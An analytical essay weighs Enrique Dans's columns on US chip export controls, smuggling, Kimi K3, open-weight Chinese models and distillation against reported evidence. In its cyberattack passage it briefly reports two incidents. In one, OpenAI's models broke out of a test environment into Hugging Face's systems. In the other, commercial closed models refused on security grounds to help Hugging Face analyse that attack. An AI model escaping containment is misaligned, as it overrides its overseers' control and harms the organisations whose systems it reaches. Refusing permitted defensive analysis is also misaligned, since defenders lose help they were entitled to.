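Dans (2025), in *La insoportable levedad de las sanciones* ("The unbearable lightness of sanctions"), describes American policy as a tragicomedy in which sanctions stay firm until somebody important calls, visits the White House or brings an expensive gift. He correctly notes that the H20 licence appeared two days after Huang's last meeting with Trump. He calls the procedure opaque and says there was no criterion. He leaves out the 15% share, which was already public and would have been his best example.

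"No criterion" is a slight overstatement. Ray Wang, an analyst who spoke to Fortune (2025), linked the licences to the trade truce with Beijing, which was using its rare earth metals to put pressure on Washington. That is a reason, but an awkward one for a government that had blocked the same chip on national security grounds four months earlier.

Later events have strengthened Dans's complaint about procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Trump has suggested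 that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on one suspect company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

This complaint is separate from Dans's case against the controls, but the column mixes the two. The decision he attacks loosened a control that he opposes. If denying chips to China helps Huawei, then selling H20s to China should hurt Huawei, and Dans ought to welcome that result whatever he thinks of the Oval Office. His position is consistent if he wants Washington to lift the controls through a published rule that applies to everyone, and his demand for rules that are "the same for all" suggests he does. But a supporter of strict controls could make the same complaint. Amodei objected to the H200 decision because it gave away too much.

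For the backfire argument, Dans relies on Huang, who said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Dans quotes the figures correctly, but they show only that Nvidia lost business, as one would expect when its government forbids it to sell its best products. They don't show whether China has more compute than it would have had without the controls. If Chinese companies used to buy 95 good chips from Nvidia and now buy 50 weak ones from Nvidia and 50 even weaker ones from Huawei, Nvidia's share has fallen by about half and the buyers are worse off.

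Dans concedes that the worry about military uses of Chinese AI is "possibly even legitimate", but sets it aside because, he argues, badly designed sanctions only speed up China's own development. He offers no other argument against the worry, so it remains unanswered if the controls do slow China down.

Dans also opposes the controls for a reason that doesn't depend on their failing. "The world needs counterweights", he writes, and he wants Europe to cooperate with China, without trusting it blindly, and sometimes to say no to Washington. He would dislike the world with one leading power that Amodei considers the good outcome, even if the controls could produce it. His wish for counterweights is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the controls speed up China, since somebody who wants a stronger China as a counterweight should be pleased if American policy is creating one. Dans answers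 that the technological cold war damages companies and slows science on all sides, which is plausible but is a different complaint.

### ASML and two-nanometre chips

Dans asks why an American company can get round the sanctions with a couple of visits while ASML has to obey them. He writes that the Dutch company must stop supplying equipment with which China "could be making" chips of two nanometres or less. He is wrong, because the machines ASML can often no longer sell to China are deep ultraviolet ones, and no manufacturer makes two-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet light. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, as Dans more or less says a few paragraphs earlier.

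Dans also overstates ASML's losses up to that point. Its sales to China rose from about 2.9 billion euros in 2022 to about 10.2 billion in 2024, partly because Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy machines before the rules tightened. But in October 2025 ASML warned that its sales to China would fall significantly in 2026, so the damage he described may have come later than he thought.

The difference between chips and the machines that make them answers his question better than favouritism does, at least partly. Washington also restricts American makers of chipmaking equipment, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the policy distinguishes machines from chips as well as Europeans from Americans. A machine lets China make chips for years, while a chip only does one buyer's calculations until it wears out. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers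 hooked on American technology, which should appeal to anyone who takes the backfire argument seriously. Chip sales take customers away from Huawei, and the ban on machines limits what Huawei can make for the customers it keeps. Dans's sense of injustice is still understandable, since Washington chose this policy and a Dutch company bears some of its cost. Bills now before the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

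### Smuggling

Amodei's case depends on controls that are "well-enforced". He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth.

The known cases are mostly smaller than that. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Dennis also reports that the agency responsible for stopping this has very little money. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reports that blacklisted universities have obtained the chips too. The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion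 that it was diverting chips to China, and Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a woman who used to run Megaspeed. There were no public charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Detected cases show only the minimum amount of smuggling, so they can't prove that Amodei's ceiling holds. They also complicate the argument that the controls backfire, because smuggled chips, like rented ones, relieve the pressure that argument depends on. In February 2026 a US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If that is true, the controls had a serious gap, and DeepSeek's later success is weak evidence of what a company can do without the best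 American hardware.

### Whether the controls have backfired

John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, argued more carefully than Dans did that engineers who can't buy more compute have a strong incentive to use what they have efficiently. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links is a clear example, since a company with unlimited H100s would have had little reason to do it.

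The evidence from hardware is stronger. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60 to 80% of the H100's performance when running models, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE. ECIPE adds that Nvidia's chips are still hard to replace because over four million developers use its CUDA software. A ban on Nvidia's products weakens that advantage by forcing developers to learn other software. China is also trying to build its own advanced chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. China might have tried this anyway, but the ban surely made it more urgent.

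On AI models the evidence points the other way, and much of it comes from DeepSeek, whose own statements suggest that it lost more from scarcity than it gained. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In August 2025, two days after Dans's column, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model because it could not train it successfully on Huawei's chips. That December, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

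Some of Huawei's progress also depended less on Chinese factories than it seems. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in March 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million AI processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in Taiwan. He concludes that enforcement was weak but that the controls are still worth having. The finding matters for Dans's argument because those dies went into chips that are usually counted as Chinese.

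To settle the question, one would have to compare China today with a China that never faced controls. The equation of Ho and colleagues, in which capability depends on compute and on the quality of a developer's methods, shows how large the effect of scarcity would have to be. Let *C*₁ and *b*₁ be a Chinese developer's compute and methods under controls, and *C*₀ and *b*₀ what it would have had without them. The controls have improved its models only if

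*b*₁ − *b*₀ > *k* × ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁)

If the controls cut the developer's compute to a quarter, then with *k* at 0.168 the right-hand side is 0.23. Methods at the frontier improve by 0.297 a year, so scarcity would have to push the developer's methods more than nine months beyond where they would otherwise have been. That would be a large gain, even before rivals copy the new methods.

Nobody can observe *b*₀, but comparing Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad with those that have to train on Huawei's at home would come close. If Dans is right, the companies using Huawei's chips should need less compute for the same capability, by enough to make up for having less. The comparison would have to account for wealth, because the companies that rent abroad also tend to be the richest.

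The H200 episode is the closest thing to an experiment on how the controls affect chipmakers. Washington allowed some H200 sales to China, but Beijing kept most of the chips out to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted them. Beijing evidently agrees with Dans that imports would take business from Huawei. But it can protect Huawei by itself, so it might have restricted imports even without American controls, whereas step 5 of Dans's argument assumes that China would have kept importing. Dans could reply that Beijing became so wary of American chips only because Washington had shown that it would cut them off.

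## Kimi K3 and the dispute over open Chinese models

Dans returned to the subject in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. In *Kimi K3 y la estrategia que Silicon Valley no quiere entender* (2026) ("Kimi K3 and the strategy Silicon Valley does not want to understand"), he describes a feeling of déjà vu because a Chinese model has again appeared, apparently out of nowhere, and equals or beats American systems that cost far more. He writes that nobody can treat DeepSeek as an anomaly any longer, because China has an "ecosystem" of companies that compete fiercely and build on one another's open models. At the end of the month he wrote about the American reaction in an Invertia column, *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto* (2026) ("The empire of black boxes discovers the fear of open source"), and a companion post, *La apertura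 que Silicon Valley quiere cerrar* (2026) ("The openness that Silicon Valley wants to close").

### Kimi K3's performance and price

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and can take in a million tokens at once. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but K3 is sparser. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token (1.8%), while V3's picks 8 of 256 (3.1%).

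The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world on its index of nine evaluations, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured what each model cost per task:

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | closed | above K3 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | closed | about level with K3 | $1.80 |
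| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | open | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 44 | $0.04 |

Dans is right about K3's price advantage over Opus 4.8, which cost nearly twice as much for similar results, but wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did better for about 10% more. His column describes Chinese prices as "radically lower". That is true of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its previous model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both leading American models in blind tests of interface programming. Dans was more careful about rankings than about prices, and warned his readers not to turn a benchmark into "revealed truth".

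Estimates from 2026 put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. *La IA de código abierto es una cobertura imperfecta* (Kwok, 2026) reports an estimate of about four months from Epoch AI. All of these estimates predate the current models, which include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis now recommends K3.1 Pro in place of K3 in *Kimi K3の知能、性能、料金の分析*. The best Chinese open models are probably still some months behind.

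Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so a four-month gap is about 0.18 units. Their equation implies that a developer with equally good methods would be four months behind if it had a third of its rivals' compute, and eight months behind if it had a ninth. If American companies have a larger advantage in compute than that, Chinese developers must be making up the difference with something else, which Dans thinks is better mathematics.

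### Scarcity and scale

His claim about the chip controls had become milder by this time. In the K3 post he concedes that they have slowed China "in some respects", but says they also created a "brutal" incentive to use every processor better. A company that can't buy ten times more hardware has to activate only part of its model, use less precise numbers and remove bottlenecks. Scarcity, he argues, becomes evolutionary pressure when it is "well managed". This position is easier to defend than his 2023 argument because both effects can be real, but unlike that argument, it leaves open whether China gained or lost on balance.

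Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, agrees with Dans about the incentive. She said at the World Economic Forum that her company had no "luxury to simply scale up compute", which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

Yet K3 is a poor example of the contrast Dans draws between American scale and Chinese efficiency. Moonshot advertises its "sustained push at the scaling frontier", and K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, the company's model of July 2025. Moonshot also says that better architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that the whole field improved about sixfold in the year between the two models. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the sixfold estimate is rough, but they are not evidence that Moonshot's methods are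 improving unusually fast.

Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Dans mentions this as proof of K3's popularity, but it is equally good evidence that Moonshot lacked chips. The shortage also suggests a motive for openness that Dans overlooks. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own hardware, so a developer that can't get enough chips has more to gain from publishing its weights than one that can.

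### Dans's case for open models

Dans considers openness more important than any ranking. "It is industrial policy", he writes, not altruism or academic naivety. He thinks China only needs a model that is nearly as good as the best one, much cheaper and free to download. He argues that companies will soon run AI agents that consume millions of tokens all day, and that price differences will then decide how they build their systems. A company that runs a model itself can also adapt it to its own data without sending every query to a foreign supplier, and it doesn't have to accept the terms set by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

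American companies already behave as he describes. Fortune reports that the maker of the programming tool Cursor used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi lower-level work. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that customers were moving to cheap Chinese models even before K3. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimates that these customers get about 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost.

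Running K3 on one's own machines is expensive. Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s, and the company recommends 64 chips or more. At $30,000 each, 64 chips cost about $1.9 million. Renting them at $2 an hour each, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, would cost $128 an hour, the price of 8.5 million output tokens from Moonshot. Only a company that used the model very heavily would save money by renting. Smaller open models are much easier to run, and a customer who can't host K3 still benefits if several cloud companies do, because they have to compete on price.

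Kwok points out that the Trump administration's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable gave companies and governments worried about depending on one supplier a new reason to look for alternatives. Kwok still calls open models an imperfect hedge, because closed models come packaged with chips, storage and service guarantees.

Dans promises independence, but he ends his column by writing that giving away part of the technology may be the most effective way "to control everything that is built on top". If so, customers who leave OpenAI may come to depend on China. They would be better off in one respect, because nobody can take back weights they have already downloaded, but they would still need Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones.

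### The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and 20 other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Four days earlier, reports said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". They admit that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want the United States to lead in open models, so they are defending openness more than they are defending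 China.

Dans writes that each company "speaks of universal principles, but protects a very specific balance sheet", and he rejects the view that the dispute is between naive idealists and responsible guardians. OpenAI and Anthropic have invested enormous sums and need their models to stay scarce. Nvidia sells processors for any model, Microsoft sells cloud capacity, Meta doesn't want its products to depend on a competitor, and Hugging Face's business depends on the exchange of open models. He also finds it hypocritical that companies that complained about European regulation now ask Washington for barriers against rivals.

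Dans applies this test to both camps, which is fair. But in the companion post he says that not all of these agendas are "equally respectable", and the only reason he gives is the openness he already favours.

His account of OpenAI was also out of date. Two days before the column appeared, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had joined the letter over the weekend of 25 July. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 270 names, including both companies but not Anthropic. OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter leaves room for legal action against unlawful copying, and the company may have kept lobbying against particular Chinese companies. Still, if selling closed models were enough to explain who stayed away, OpenAI and Google would not have signed.

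Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He writes that the company has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that harmless ones are a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, but it would do nothing about his two fears. One is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret and only for its army. The other is that somebody uses a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He proposes instead that the United States should:

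- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling;
- crack down on industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei was answering people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, and his denial doesn't refute Dans's charge. That charge is mostly about restrictions, compulsory evaluations and sanctions, and Amodei does want compulsory tests and action against distillation. The three measures Dans describes could all help Anthropic commercially. Even a neutral test might be harder on open models, because a closed developer can add safeguards after release, while an open one can't be sure that anybody will use them. The fears about safety can still be reasonable. Amodei's best example is biology, where a model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines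 and other defences take years. Dans doesn't address this in his column, where he treats safety only as an excuse for protecting a business.

The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, so closed weights did not prevent an accident. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open ones. That supports the signatories' point about defenders, but one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

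Chinese models may also be less secure than American ones. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind on security, and warned of risks to application developers, consumers and national security. Dans argues that a ban would deprive American start-ups of cheap tools and send innovation to other countries. That is a good argument against a general ban, but not for exempting Chinese models from the safety tests that Amodei wants for everyone.

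### Distillation

Distillation is the most damaging issue for Dans's account of Chinese efficiency. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This takes much less compute than discovering good answers from scratch. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models.

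The question came up as soon as R1 did. On 29 January 2025 Dans reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no merit in DeepSeek because it had copied OpenAI's methods, and that DeepSeek's model sometimes called itself ChatGPT. He replied that OpenAI could never accuse DeepSeek of a crime, "considering all those that OpenAI itself committed" when it gathered training data. A week later Dans wrote as a plain fact that DeepSeek had used what OpenAI had obtained, just as OpenAI had appropriated nearly everything on the open web. (DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though web pages in its data contained some.)

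Dans gave a similar answer in a July 2026 column, after Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using millions of fraudulent exchanges to extract Claude's capabilities. He says the accusation "deserves attention" but calls it selective, because he says American companies trained on other people's work without asking or paying. He accepts that the authorities should investigate fraudulent access and breach of contract, but adds that "even that is debatable".

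The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it concerns only who has the right to complain. OpenAI's past conduct has no bearing on whether distillation explains the quality of Chinese models.

Dans argues that even if Chinese progress rested partly on American models, this would not explain the efficiency, the architecture or the ability to turn it all into cheap open systems. He is right about the architecture. Nobody can learn from Claude's answers how to route tokens among 896 experts, and DeepSeek invented and published its technique of scoring groups of answers. Chan also thinks distillation alone can't explain how close K3 is to the American leaders.

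His argument is weaker on efficiency, which means capability for a given amount of compute. In Ho and colleagues' equation, distillation raises *b*, the term for a developer's methods, because the model improves without the developer using more compute. If copied answers raise a model's capability by 0.18 units, the developer appears to need only a third of the compute it would otherwise have needed. Outsiders would credit its engineers with a threefold saving, even though another company had done part of the work. Amodei makes this argument in his statement, saying that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and can bring it within a few months of the American frontier but never past it.

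The Trump administration has taken the American developers' side. It regards industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies as "adversarial" and has threatened sanctions, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Chan says that nearly all the major American developers have reported such campaigns against their own models, but that the campaigns are hard to distinguish from legitimate use. If the reports are right, the copying is widespread, but they don't establish how much it has helped the Chinese companies.

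K3 trails the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because American developers block many requests for exploits, which would leave a rival with fewer answers to copy. But CAISI based K3's cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and Moonshot may have trained less on this kind of work.

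If distillation matters a great deal, Dans's argument needs more than a minor revision. Frugal Chinese developers would depend on the expensive American training runs that he calls wasteful, and would fall behind if American companies managed to protect their models' outputs. The export controls would still have changed Chinese behaviour, since a company short of compute has a strong reason to distil. But they would have encouraged copying as well as invention, and his argument that the controls backfired depends on their having encouraged invention.

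### China, Europe and the missing Tiananmen

Dans's enthusiasm for Chinese models has always had a political side, which has changed more than his views on chips. His column of 29 January 2025 ends by asking readers whether it suits them better to align with Chinese frugality and efficiency or with the boasting of "an unpresentable bully called Trump". The question compares China's best engineering with the US president, so the answer is obvious. In August 2025 Dans was less enthusiastic, saying that China was neither a panacea nor "an easy partner", but that on many fronts it was beginning to be a reasonable one.

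By January 2026 he had rejected the choice between the United States and China. In *La nueva geopolítica tecnológica ya no va de Estados Unidos contra China* (2026) ("The new technological geopolitics is no longer about the United States against China"), he describes both countries as "technological empires" that put their own strategic interests first. He argues that control of data centres, compute and models matters most, along with the jurisdiction they fall under. He points to India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which invest in their own infrastructure and diversify their alliances. Europe, he says, has relied on regulation instead and still depends on American cloud services, Asian hardware and foreign models. He wants it to have an industrial strategy, sustained investment and its own compute.

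This is his most convincing position, and his praise of Kimi K3 six months later is partly consistent with it. A European company that runs Chinese weights in a European data centre doesn't depend on the American cloud, and no foreign government can switch its model off. But it hasn't gained the ability to train a model, and it probably runs this one on Nvidia chips. Open weights could give Europe time to build the capacity Dans asked for in January. His July column is about American mistakes and Chinese cleverness, and he doesn't discuss what Europe should do with that time.

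Dans disagrees with himself most openly about censorship. On 29 January 2025 he wrote that the ideological restrictions in Chinese models affect only people who ask about Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, and don't matter to the vast majority of companies. On 5 February he wrote that people don't usually ask a model about Tiananmen, but that if the events are missing from it, they will "possibly" disappear from our collective memory.

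Both can be true, because the first is about a single buyer and the second is about everybody. A company that sorts invoices with DeepSeek isn't affected if the model won't answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. But if schools, publishers and search engines all choose models on price, the omission spreads even though none of them chose it. The first statement is also too broad, since many businesses use models to answer questions from the public and would pass the omissions on to their customers. CAISI's warning about DeepSeek's models covered censorship as well as security.

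Openness is a partial remedy, and Dans could have used it in his argument. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, while customers of a closed model have to accept the owner's choices. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that answers questions about Tiananmen. But somebody has to notice what is missing and pay to restore it. The companies Dans has in mind want a good model at a reasonable price, so they have little reason to do either.
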